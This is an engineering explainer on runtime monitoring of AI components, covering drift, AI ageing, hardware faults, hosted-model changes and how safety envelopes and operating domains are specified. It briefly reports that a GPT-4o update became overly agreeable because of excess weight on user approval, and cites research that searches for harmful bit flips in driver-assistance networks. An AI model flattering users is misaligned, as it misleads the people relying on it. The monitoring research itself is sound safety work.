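# Monitoring AI Components for Behavioural Drift and Forcing Them into a Safe State

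## What it means to monitor an AI component and fall back to a safe state

Runtime monitoring of artificial intelligence is a branch of safety engineering that aims to keep a whole machine safe when a learned model doing part of its work goes wrong. Such machines include cars, aircraft, industrial robots and medical devices. An AI component is a learned model, together with the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs, that performs one function inside a larger system. A monitor is a separate function that observes the component or its surroundings and decides whether the system may keep relying on the component. If not, the machine moves to a safe state, which is a condition of the whole system in which the risk is acceptably low and can stay low for as long as necessary.

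An AI component needs monitoring and a safe state to fall back to because it operates for years after it is approved. In that time it can meet conditions it was not built for. It can also show behavioural drift, a change over time in how its outputs relate to what is correct or safe.

### A shuttle in fog

For example, a driverless shuttle might carry visitors around a hospital campus. An AI component detects pedestrians in camera images, and ordinary planning software brakes for anyone on the component's list. The component's model was trained mostly on images taken in clear weather, so it finds fewer people when fog reduces the contrast. It still produces a list for every image, on time and in the right format. An empty road would also produce a short list, so the planner does not slow the shuttle.

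The monitor instead measures how far along the road the camera can still resolve kerb markings whose positions are on the map. It compares that distance with a limit the engineers fixed before release, which requires the shuttle to be able to detect a person from beyond its stopping distance. The limit is part of the safety envelope, the set of conditions, system states and outputs within which the component may act. Much of the envelope usually comes from the operational design domain, the stated weather, places and speeds for which the designers built the component. Spray from a passing lorry can block the view for a moment, so the monitor waits for several poor images in a row before it determines that the detector may no longer set the speed. The shuttle keeps moving during this wait.

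The shuttle then slows until it can again stop within the camera's useful range. This is a degraded mode, in which a system keeps operating with less speed, range or authority. If the fog thickens, the shuttle pulls into the next bay, holds its brakes and calls a remote operator. Standing in the bay is its safe state. Switching off the detector alone would not put the shuttle in a safe state, because travelling at full speed without pedestrian detection would make it less safe than before.

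The monitor can be wrong in two ways. It may raise a false alarm, for example when low sun on a wet lens washes out the kerb markings but the detector still finds everyone. The shuttle then slows to a crawl unnecessarily. The monitor may also miss a failure of the component, for example when a patch of fog hides one pedestrian from the detector but leaves the markings clear. This is called a missed detection, a term used here only for the monitor's errors and not for pedestrians the AI component overlooks. Making the monitor stricter generally reduces missed detections but increases false alarms.

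### From interlocks to learned components

No step in this sequence requires machine learning. Omron's *What Is Functional Safety?*, an explainer from a maker of industrial controls, gives the simple example of a thermal sensor in an electric motor's windings that cuts the power before the motor overheats. This cut-out is an instance of functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. Heat-resistant insulation could protect against the same hazard, but it would not count as functional safety. Interlocks are also functional safety devices, and one common type stops a press when somebody opens its guard.

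The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published definitions for this field in 1998 as part of its general standard, IEC 61508. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) replaced them. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that extends the field to AI, adopts the core terms. Harm is injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A safety function is intended to achieve or maintain a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event. The process industry defines a safe state by the condition of the process, regardless of the condition of the controller. Schneider Electric's glossary reproduces the definition as "State of the process when safety is achieved".

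Hazard, fault and failure are easily confused. A heavy vehicle moving among people is a hazard even when every part of it works. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), the usual reference for the other two terms, sets out a causal chain. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it. In the shuttle, the fault is a training set with too little fog in it, which lay dormant all summer. When the fog comes, the detector leaves a person off its list, and the component has failed. The shuttle itself has not failed at that point, because the incomplete list is still an internal error for the vehicle as a whole. A monitor has the time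 between the component's failure and the vehicle's to work.

The older tradition also had monitors in the full sense. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes them as observing a system's inputs, states, outputs and environment, and checking them against safety properties that experts derived from an analysis of the whole system. Such a monitor can treat an AI component as a black box if it has another source of information about the world. However, it is difficult to turn a requirement on the system ("do not hit anyone") into a criterion for one model's output. Many designs avoid part of that difficulty by leaving the learned model unverified and placing a simpler, verifiable monitor beside it. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) calls this pairing runtime assurance and describes the limited performance of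 the simple monitors as a major bottleneck.

Standards have been slow to follow. *Standards Development*, from an industry group called the 61508 Association, dates the third edition of IEC 61508 to early 2027. According to draft text from BSI, the British standards body, that edition will cover a first class of AI software directly, and a second class only in combination with the additional requirements in a companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the companion's worked examples, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

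### Why testing before release is not enough

An engineer can test a motor cut-out more or less completely because its specification is one simple rule, which is to open the circuit above a set temperature. Nobody can write such a rule for a pedestrian detector. People come in wheelchairs, in costumes, behind umbrellas and half behind parked cars, so developers supply examples instead of a definition. ISO/IEC list the lack of a prior specification first among the problems of verifying AI, and limited test coverage not far below it. A test set is a sample of situations, and a good score shows that the component handles situations like those in the sample. Adding data does not automatically help with other situations. The same report warns that when common cases keep reinforcing a model, they can steer it away from rare but equally real ones.

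The missing specification also changes what counts as a malfunction. In the shuttle, the camera, the processor and the code all worked as their makers intended. Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* that the car industry needed separate standards for this reason. ISO 26262 covers hardware faults and software errors, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise from a function's limits when no part has malfunctioned. ISO/PAS 8800 adds problems specific to AI, such as gaps in the training data.

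A second reason is how the component fails. Conventional software that goes wrong often crashes, throws an exception or returns an error code, so other parts of the system can react. A learned model typically returns an answer whatever the input. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) calls an output that is confident and wrong, with no error signal to the rest of the system, a silent failure. Avizienis and colleagues had earlier given the term an almost opposite meaning, a failure in which the system delivers no output at all. They would class the foggy detector's error as an unsignaled content failure.

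Yang and Wang measured how common such failures are under stress by putting a widely used image-recognition network, YOLOv4, through 200 scenes in a driving simulator. For any object it classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead, the network had to keep a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames. It was 99 per cent reliable in the 100 ordinary scenes. In 100 harder ones, with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians, it broke the requirement 31 times and gave no internal sign of trouble. A small monitor, generated automatically from the written requirement, flagged 29 of the 31. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary scenes, although with only 100 of them the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6 per cent. In one of the flagged runs, low sun saturated the camera for about a second and a half, the network lost a nearby pedestrian for 12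 frames, and the monitor flagged that a tracked person had vanished without leaving the area.

The result of 29 out of 31 deserves some caution, because Yang and Wang counted failures largely by the same requirement that the monitor evaluates, so a high score was nearly guaranteed. The two misses are more informative. In both, the network gave a pedestrian some other label, such as "statue", with high confidence, and a rule about the steadiness of pedestrian detections does not apply to an object that was never labelled a pedestrian. Yang and Wang propose a further rule, that a true pedestrian must never be labelled "statue", but checking it requires knowing what the object truly is, and a vehicle on the road can get that information only from another sensor.

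Even a perfect test would go out of date, because the world changes after release. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, describes gradual loss of performance as a major problem for models in service, often caused by changes in their input data. Owners also replace cameras or retrain the model, and even an improvement makes the component different from the version that passed the tests.

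Testing is still necessary, though Yang and Wang come close to saying otherwise when they call perfect validation before deployment a futile aim. The shuttle's monitor compares sight distance with a limit, and that limit is useful only if someone has measured how the detector performs as visibility falls.

### Milliseconds and weeks

Monitoring takes place on two time scales. Fast monitoring checks each decision, or each short run of decisions, within milliseconds and can trigger a safe state. It runs on board because a hazard a few metres ahead leaves no time to wait for an outside response. Slow monitoring tracks trends over weeks, often across a whole fleet. Engineers use the results to decide whether the component may keep operating unchanged or should be restricted to daylight, retrained or withdrawn. *CUBICS* (2026) makes much the same distinction between runtime monitoring, which triggers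 mitigation when a constraint might be violated, and continuous safety assurance, which keeps the safety argument valid over the system's life.

Fast and slow monitoring cannot replace each other. Suppose that pedestrians change into dark winter coats and the shuttle's detector misses slightly more of them than it did in summer. No single image looks abnormal and no limit is exceeded, so the fast monitor has nothing to flag. Only a count over many journeys reveals the change, but that count cannot trigger the brakes. The two also use different information. As Naveed and colleagues note, correct answers are often unavailable while a system runs, so a monitor has to rely on proxies such as a shift in the inputs. Slow monitoring can wait for correct answers if the operator pays people to review the recordings.

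The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating a real counterpart of the fog case since October 2024. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. Its monitor, the "degradation detection system", should recognise poor visibility and warn the driver, who is the fallback. NHTSA identified nine crashes in glare, fog or similar conditions, one of them fatal. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect the impaired visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Nine crashes among an estimated 2.4 million vehicles do not yield a failure rate, since nobody has published how often the monitor warned in time, and the defect remains an allegation. The cases do show that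 poor visibility can impair both a monitor and the component it guards when they depend on the same cameras.

NHTSA's follow-up letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asks Tesla how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged or hand over, and how long after the alert it disengages. These times matter because a correct alarm that leaves the driver no time to react is hardly safer than a missed detection. The letter also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

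The slow loop also had problems. Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to the regulator seven months later, in late June 2024, and began work on an update to the monitor the next day. Tesla later concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. It also described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes these limits could have led to under-reporting, which would make a trend in crashes harder to detect.

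*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines with learned control, proposes that designers write down, for each monitored condition, the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and who has the authority to confirm or resolve the event. This practice would work on either scale. On the fast scale, the deadline may be a fraction of a second, and software must have the authority. On the slow scale, people have the authority, and designers are most likely to leave the deadline blank.

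The fast monitor's alarms can also serve as input to the slow one. The survey lists frequent interventions by safety filters, repeated replanning and rising uncertainty as signs that margins are shrinking, even when no single event amounts to a failure. *CUBICS* notes that most runtime monitors report only whether a constraint has been violated, without giving a probability of failure, so estimating risk from these alarms takes further work. Once the engineers have found the cause, they restrict or update the component and validate it again before restoring its full authority. A minor change may need only tests of the parts it affected, whereas a change to the component's core behaviour may require re-evaluating the whole system.

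## How the behaviour of a deployed AI component drifts and ages

The shuttle's detector failed in fog although nobody had altered its model. A dirty lens, a worn chip or a software update could have produced the same missing pedestrian, and each would need a different repair. One formula helps to separate these causes. Let x stand for an input, such as a camera image, and y for the correct answer, such as the positions of the people in it. The model computes f(x), and a loss ℓ measures how bad that answer is when the truth is y. The component's average loss at time t is

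R(t) = Σ Pₜ(x) Pₜ(y|x) ℓ(fₜ(x), y),

summed over all inputs and answers. Pₜ(x) describes how often each input occurs at that time, and Pₜ(y|x) how often each answer is the correct one for that input. Their product is the joint distribution, a full statistical description of the situations the component meets.

Developers usually freeze a model's weights, the numbers set in training, before release. As long as the chip computes correctly, f then stays fixed in service, and the average loss can change only if the joint distribution does.

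### When the world changes around a frozen model

In covariate shift, which Naveed and colleagues also call data drift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. For example, fog makes low-contrast images more common, but a faint figure in such an image is still a person. A model that had learned the right answer for every possible image would stay accurate, but a real model has dormant faults where it had few training examples, and the shift activates them.

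A change in class frequencies is easier to follow if one factors the joint distribution the other way, as P(y)P(x|y). The mix of correct answers, P(y), changes, while the appearance of each kind of case, P(x|y), stays the same. Suppose a clinic's model recognises 90 per cent of pneumonia cases on chest scans and correctly clears 90 per cent of healthy patients. When 10 per cent of the patients have pneumonia, 1.2 per cent of those the model clears are ill. If an epidemic raises the proportion with pneumonia to 40 per cent, 6.9 per cent of the cleared patients are ill, even though the model recognises pneumonia as well as before. By Bayes' rule, an ambiguous scan is also more likely to show pneumonia during the epidemic, so P(y|x) changes too. Such shifts rarely occur alone, as Naveed and colleagues note. An epidemic may also bring in younger or sicker patients, whose scans look different.

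Concept drift is a change in the relation between input and correct output, so that the same input now calls for a different output. For example, a hospital model might warn of internal bleeding from pulse and blood pressure. Beta blockers, a common heart medicine, keep the pulse low. If doctors start to prescribe them more widely, a normal pulse becomes weaker evidence against bleeding, and training on more data from earlier years would only reinforce the outdated rule. If the model had also received each patient's prescriptions, the same event would have been a covariate shift, because the relation between bleeding and the full set of inputs would not have changed. Concept drift can therefore be a sign that the model lacks a relevant input.

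### The study that named AI ageing

AI ageing is the decline in a model's quality as time passes after its last training. Vela, Sharp and colleagues introduced the term in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022) and looked for the effect in 32 datasets from four industries: next-day temperature and humidity in Basel, waiting times at four hospital outpatient facilities, departure delays at 15 US airports, and next-day closing prices of 11 shares. Each dataset covered several years and had no gaps or abrupt jumps in the quantity to predict. The researchers trained four standard types of model on each dataset, making 128 model-dataset pairs. The types were ridge regression (a linear method), a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network.

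For each pair they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each simulation picked a random release date t₀, trained the model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from dT days later. The largest dT was half the length of the dataset. They then computed the relative error

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀),

where MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. A ratio of 1 means that the model is as good as it was at release. A ratio of 2 means that its squared error has doubled. Vela and colleagues observed degradation in 91 per cent of the pairs.

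Model quality degraded in several ways. In the gradual pattern, error grew no faster than linearly, with occasional recoveries. In the explosive pattern, a model kept its quality for a long time and then lost it abruptly. One neural network predicted well for a year before its error climbed, while ridge regression on the same data stayed accurate throughout. Other models showed growing variance. They still did reasonably well on average, but the gap between their better and worse results widened markedly with age. A fleet operator who watched only the average would miss the deterioration in the worst vehicles. Some errors also rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, even for predictions less than an hour ahead and in data with no visible seasonal pattern.

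A frozen model is a fixed function, so its expected error can change only if the joint distribution changes. Vela and colleagues nevertheless conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon, which data drift can trigger but not entirely explain. They point out that two models can perform quite differently on the same data, and that random release dates reduce the influence of any long-term trend. Their experiment does not support so strong a conclusion. Random release dates spread the simulations over the calendar, but the world still changes between t₀ and t₀ + dT in every simulation.

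The comparison between models shows that the same mild drift can ruin one model and leave another almost untouched. A random forest, for example, averages outcomes from its training data, so it cannot predict a share price above the highest it was trained on. If the price rises steadily past that level, the forest's predictions will fail without any jump in the data, whereas a linear model can follow the rise. An engineer therefore cannot tell from a chart of a model's inputs how long it will remain useful.

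The 91 per cent applies only to the 128 pairs tested, though people often quote it as the share of all AI models that degrade. All the pairs used regression models, which predict a quantity, and none processed images or controlled a machine. The pairs are also not independent, since the data include 11 shares in one stock market, which tend to move together. Vela and colleagues admitted only pairs with a good initial fit, an R² between 0.7 and 0.9, where R² is the share of the outcome's variation that a model explains. Selecting for early success can by itself create an apparent decline, because some of that success was luck. However, the median ratio stayed close to 1 shortly after training, which suggests that selection is not the main explanation.

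The larger gap is that Vela and colleagues give no threshold for counting a pair as degraded, so the 91 per cent could include both slight and severe losses. When they estimate how long models stay accurate, they use E_rel below 2 as the criterion, but the effect of a given ratio depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. If the outcome varies as much as before, doubling the squared error lowers an R² of 0.9 to 0.8, which may still be serviceable, but lowers an R² of 0.7 to 0.4. None of these figures measures danger, which for a braking function depends on how often the error is large enough to cause a collision. That frequency can rise while the model's average error stays flat.

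Research on language models also finds that performance falls as training data ages, and some of it predates what Vela and colleagues called the first analysis of AI ageing. *Mind the Gap* (2021) trained 11 models on equal amounts of text, moving the training period back in six-month steps as far as September 2012, and tested them all on text from 2018 and 2019. The models predicted the text less well as the gap grew, and since the amount of training text was the same, its age is the likely reason. *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021) summarises such losses as the slope of a straight line fitted to performance against the time between training and use. The slope is useful for planning retraining, but it would hide the explosive pattern, because a model that holds steady for a year and then collapses can have the same slope as one that declines steadily.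 These language studies do not give an ageing rate for a pedestrian detector.

A component that stores information as it works can age even when neither its weights nor its surroundings change. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) examines AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out long tasks and keeps a memory between sessions. The memory degrades as the agent compresses and revises it and as entries interfere with one another. The agent becomes less reliable, although its replies can remain well formed. If a robot keeps notes on its building, testing its model without those notes would not reveal the problem.

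### Dirty lenses and lost calibration

Hardware ageing is the wear of sensors and chips. A deteriorating camera causes covariate shift in a frozen model's inputs, because it produces different images of the same street.

Losses in detection performance can be large. Road tests for *VALISENS* (2025), which combines vehicle and roadside sensors, measured an object detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections. The detector scored 0.65 with a clear lens, 0.54 with a broken lens and 0.28 with a leaf covering part of the lens. Each condition had only 50 to 60 samples, so the ranking of the conditions is more reliable than the exact scores.

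The same project subjected cameras to accelerated ageing by repeatedly heating and cooling them. The first experiments showed no significant gradual loss of sharpness or calibration, so its engineers focused their monitoring on blockages, weather and outright faults. That seems a sensible priority, though temperature cycles do not reproduce grit, stone chips or years of wiping. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) covers some of these effects by adding simulated dirt, water, scratches and fog-like soiling to a public collection of driving images. The dirt and water come in three levels of severity, so engineers can see how a detector's performance declines as either gets worse.

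A camera can also lose its calibration, the record of which real-world direction each pixel corresponds to. Some software estimates a pedestrian's distance from the camera's height and the downward angle to the person's feet. For a camera 1.5 metres above the road and a person 30 metres away, that angle is about 2.9 degrees. If a knock tilts the camera by half a degree, the software may place the person 36 metres away. The shuttle then brakes too late, even though the image looks normal and the detector has found the pedestrian.

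### Slow transistors and corrupted results

Chip faults are different because they alter f itself. A transistor switches on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold. Heat and electrical stress gradually create defects that raise this threshold, by close to 50 millivolts over about ten years. This slows the transistor, because its delay is roughly proportional to 1/(V_dd − V_th), where V_dd is the supply voltage and V_th the threshold. If the slowest chain of transistors has not finished when the chip's clock ticks, the chip can store a wrong bit. Designers normally prevent this with a guardband, which is extra time in each clock cycle.

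*Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a 14-nanometre chip without that margin. The chip had a small network for recognising handwritten digits built directly into its circuits. On 500 test images at 0.8 volts, accuracy dropped by 30 per cent at an ageing level of 30 per cent, and by up to 70 per cent at a level of 35 per cent. The ageing level measures stress on the transistors, from none to the worst case, not the share of the chip's life that has passed. Accuracy falls this steeply because late signals mostly corrupt the high-order bits, which carry the most value, and each layer of the network passes its errors to the next.

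Slowing the clock by less than 3 per cent kept accuracy stable almost to the end of the chip's life. Transistor wear is therefore mainly a danger where designers have trimmed the guardband to gain speed or save power. Low voltage increases the danger, because the same rise in the threshold then causes a longer delay. At 0.6 volts, the simulated network had lost about half its accuracy at an ageing level of 20 per cent. Sarmadi and colleagues warn that an aged chip can start making errors within hours if it drops to a lower voltage.

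Some designs raise a chip's voltage as it wears, which restores the timing but also speeds up the wear, so another increase is soon needed. *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models ten years of this in an accelerator, a chip specialised for neural networks. It proposes delaying the increases and letting some errors through, because neural networks tolerate many of them. In earlier experiments, the tolerable rate was around one wrong bit in 10,000 for image networks, and between one in ten million and one in a thousand for a language model, depending on the operation. In the paper's test on a language model, with an allowed accuracy loss of 0.5 per cent, the policy reduced power use by an average of 14 per cent and slowed the ageing considerably. A safety engineer should hesitate before accepting this policy,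 because a loss of half a per cent in average accuracy could consist largely of errors in the rare cases that matter most.

Radiation and low voltage can also flip bits in memory. In *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025), the accuracy of two image classifiers fell as researchers injected more faults, until it levelled off at 10 per cent, the same as guessing among ten classes. The location of faults matters as well as their number. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched the networks of a production driver-assistance system for the bits and moments at which a flip would do the most harm, for example by causing unintended acceleration or steering. Their method found almost 30 times as many hazardous faults as the best earlier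 one, but a deliberate search cannot show how often radiation would flip one of these bits.

Silent data corruption is a wrong result from a chip that gives no error signal. Meta (2025) reports about one such fault per thousand devices in its data centres, often caused by defects in the silicon, compared with a historical rate of one per million for radiation-type bit flips. These rates don't transfer directly to a vehicle, which has different chips and far fewer of them, but they suggest that protection against radiation alone is no longer enough. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports that single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors in more than three million hours of simulator time on a graphics processor, and that some faults turned whole values into zero or infinity, so a test that flips one bit at a time does not reproduce many of these errors.

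Corruption can also enter during training, so even a freshly retrained model may be faulty before it is deployed. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that some errors fade as training proceeds, while others bias later updates and cause lasting damage. The size of the initial deviation is a poor predictor of which will happen. The team that trained Google's Gemini model estimated that such events could affect its training every week or two.

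### Changes people make

Engineers update models to repair drift, but the repair can itself change behaviour in unexpected places. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) gave an early demonstration by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. The June version of GPT-4 ignored the prompt's request for step-by-step reasoning, so its average reply shrank from 638 characters to about 4. It called nearly every number composite, which scores about 50 per cent on a test in which half the numbers are prime, so the lower accuracy does not necessarily mean that it had become worse at arithmetic.

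GPT-4 is a hosted model: it runs on its provider's servers, and customers reach it by name. A robot or clinical tool that relies on a hosted model could therefore change without its maker touching anything. Chen and colleagues did not show this happening within a single version, because the versions they compared were openly different, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Chauvin and colleagues looked for unannounced changes. For over four months they sent the same one-letter prompt every hour to 189 hosted endpoints and tracked the probabilities of the first piece of text in the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and no provider confirmed any. Their criterion was strict, so they may have missed smaller changes.

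Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, examined a code that OpenAI attached to its replies to identify its server configuration. Over two months and 69,600 requests, each of six model names returned between 37 and 223 different codes. These included names with a date, which are supposed to pin one version. A new code may only reflect different hardware, and the lack of detected changes at OpenAI in the earlier study is consistent with that explanation. But customers cannot tell from the name or the code whether an old safety test still applies.

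Changes to the servers that run a model can seriously degrade its output. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults, all in the company's infrastructure. From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. After engineers made a routine change to load balancing on 29 August, the share rose to 16 per cent in the worst hour on 31 August. A second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and a third, in a compiler, could discard the most probable next piece of text.

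Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the decline, in part because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. User complaints were hard to interpret because each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms. The routing was "sticky", so if one request went to the wrong server, the user's later requests were likely to go there too. A tolerable average hid persistently poor results for a minority of users, as in the growing-variance pattern of AI ageing. The company corrected the routing logic on 4 September, a month after the error began.

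Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traced weeks of complaints about the company's programming tool to changes in the software around the model, not to the servers. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, and a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. An instruction to keep replies short had passed several weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3 per cent drop. A maker that tracks only the model's version would have recorded no change during this period.

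Feedback loops arise when a component's outputs influence the data that engineers later use to train it. Suppose a hospital alarm correctly warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treat the patients in time. The records then show patients who had signs of sepsis and recovered, and a model retrained on these records may learn that the signs are harmless. User ratings can create a similar loop. Ristea and Mavroudis report that OpenAI gave too much weight to short-term user approval in an April 2025 update of its GPT-4o model. The model became unusually agreeable, and the company withdrew the update within four days.

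With online learning, a component keeps adjusting its weights in service, so every test result describes a slightly outdated version. Automatic retraining also carries a risk of "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses earlier abilities as it acquires new ones. Vela and colleagues report that many high-risk industries, including healthcare, have preferred to avoid automated retraining for such reasons. These industries keep the model frozen and accept that it will age until someone approves a replacement.

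## How the safety envelope is defined and measured

Drift can move an AI component outside its safety envelope. The envelope has several boundaries, which different people define using different information, so a component can be inside one boundary but outside another.

### Four boundaries that do not coincide

Let c stand for the conditions around the machine, such as weather and light. Let s stand for its physical state, including its speed and its distance from other objects, and x, as before, for the input to the model. Each boundary encloses a set:

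- the operating conditions, O = {c : c satisfies every condition in the written ODD}
- the training distribution, T = {x : x comes from the same distribution as the training data}
- the model scope, M = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where Ω(x) is the correct answer for x
- the recoverable states, V = {s : from s, the system can still reach a safe state without causing harm}

Designers write O, while T follows from how developers collected their data. M is a property of one trained model, so retraining changes it. V depends on the brakes, the road surface and the backup controller. For the campus shuttle, the four can come apart like this:

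| Situation | In O? | In T? | In M? | In V? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog, and the detector still finds a faint pedestrian far ahead | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clear noon, and the detector finds a distant person in a costume it has never seen | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clear noon, and the detector misses an ordinary pedestrian far ahead | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clear noon, and the detector finds a child who steps out 3 metres ahead of the shuttle at 20 km/h | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

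In the last case the detector makes no mistake. A shuttle braking at 4 metres per second squared from 20 km/h needs almost 4 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly, so only a lower speed beforehand could have prevented the collision.

The definition of M comes from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022). Guérin and colleagues brightened small photographs step by step and gave them to an image classifier. It correctly classified 93.7 per cent of the originals, 80.4 per cent at a brightness factor of 2 and 37.9 per cent at a factor of 4. It still recognised one cat at the highest factor, and it misclassified a frog in an unaltered picture. No point on the brightness scale marks where T ends. The paper concludes that engineers should judge a monitor by whether it catches the model's errors rather than whether it spots unfamiliar inputs.

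That advice is sound in the laboratory, where the images are labelled. In service, nobody knows Ω(x), so no monitor can check M directly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes instead to treat an input as in scope if the model's internal representation contains the features on which its final stage relies. Software can check this during a flight. However, a model may pick out the right features and still compute the wrong position, so the set of inputs that meet this criterion is not the same as M.

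M also depends on how much error the engineers accept. For a runway detector, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* divides the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the total area they cover, and requires a ratio of at least 0.7. The more usual threshold of 0.5 would enlarge M without any change to the detector.

### A specification for landing by camera

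The runway detector is part of a system that estimates an aircraft's position using a camera in its nose. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) defined the detector's operating conditions in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles (about 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres) from the aiming point, a marking 300 metres beyond the start of the runway. Seen from that point, it must be within 4 degrees of the centreline and between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees above the ground. It may roll or yaw by up to 10 degrees either way, and its pitch must be between level and 8 degrees nose-down.

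These limits describe a cone that narrows towards the runway. At 3 nautical miles the aircraft may be up to 390 metres to either side of the centreline, and at half a mile only 65 metres. An aircraft 2 miles out and 200 metres to the left is about 3.1 degrees off the centreline, which is inside the envelope. If it banks by 12 degrees to correct its course, it leaves the envelope at once.

Cappi and colleagues then narrowed the conditions to make the task easier. The runway must have standard markings and be fully visible, and the aircraft may be in the approach cone of only one runway, because a detector cannot easily choose between parallel ones. The visibility condition also rules out part of the approach that the distance range allows, which readers would miss if they checked each limit separately. At the near limit of 0.08 miles, the aircraft has already passed the start of the runway,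 which is therefore behind the camera.

The last restriction was clear daylight with no clouds or rain. Cappi and colleagues added it because Google Earth Studio, which generated their training images, could not simulate bad weather or realistic night scenes, not because they had found that the detector failed in bad weather. An ODD limit can therefore reflect a lack of testing, and it may become obsolete when the tools improve. Cappi and colleagues later added a second image generator that can simulate weather.

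*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* applied the specification to the training images of LARD, the public dataset that accompanies it. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images, or 64 per cent, lay inside. The check covered only the cone because the dataset has no weather records, but adding weather conditions could not have raised the figure. Cappi and colleagues had reported that the training positions span the whole cone. Both findings can be true because data can cover the whole cone and also include positions outside it, which a developer who tests only for coverage will miss.

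The same paper draws both T and M inside the ODD and says that this is a choice, but the audit undermines that assumption. The researchers had to delete more than a third of the images to make it true of T. Even then, the cone was a poor guide to M, since their monitor results imply that the retrained detector was right on 78 per cent of test images outside the cone and 80 per cent inside it. An airport's appearance may matter more, but the specification sets no limit on it, and none of the cone's six parameters describes it. After the team set some images aside for validation, the training set showed only 22 runways.

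### From "no fog" to a number

A monitor needs measurable conditions rather than a phrase such as "no fog". *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) defines such conditions for a car that parks itself. It traces hazards, such as a failure to detect an object, back to conditions such as fog, darkness and speed, then gives each condition a unit and limits. Fog is measured as visibility in metres, in five bands from 1,610 metres or more down to less than 60.

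The software needs a stricter limit than the true one, because readings are inexact and late. Suppose the shuttle needs a visibility L of 60 metres. Its sensor may read up to 20 per cent too high (ε = 0.2) and updates once a second, and the monitor waits for three low readings in a row. If visibility drops just after a reading, up to three seconds (τ) pass before the monitor acts. If visibility can fall by 2 metres per second (r) as the shuttle enters a fog bank, the software limit should be

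(1 + ε)(L + rτ) = 1.2 × (60 + 2 × 3) ≈ 79 metres.

The margin reduces availability somewhat. If the sensor reads 20 per cent too low, the shuttle will slow down when the true visibility is still 99 metres.

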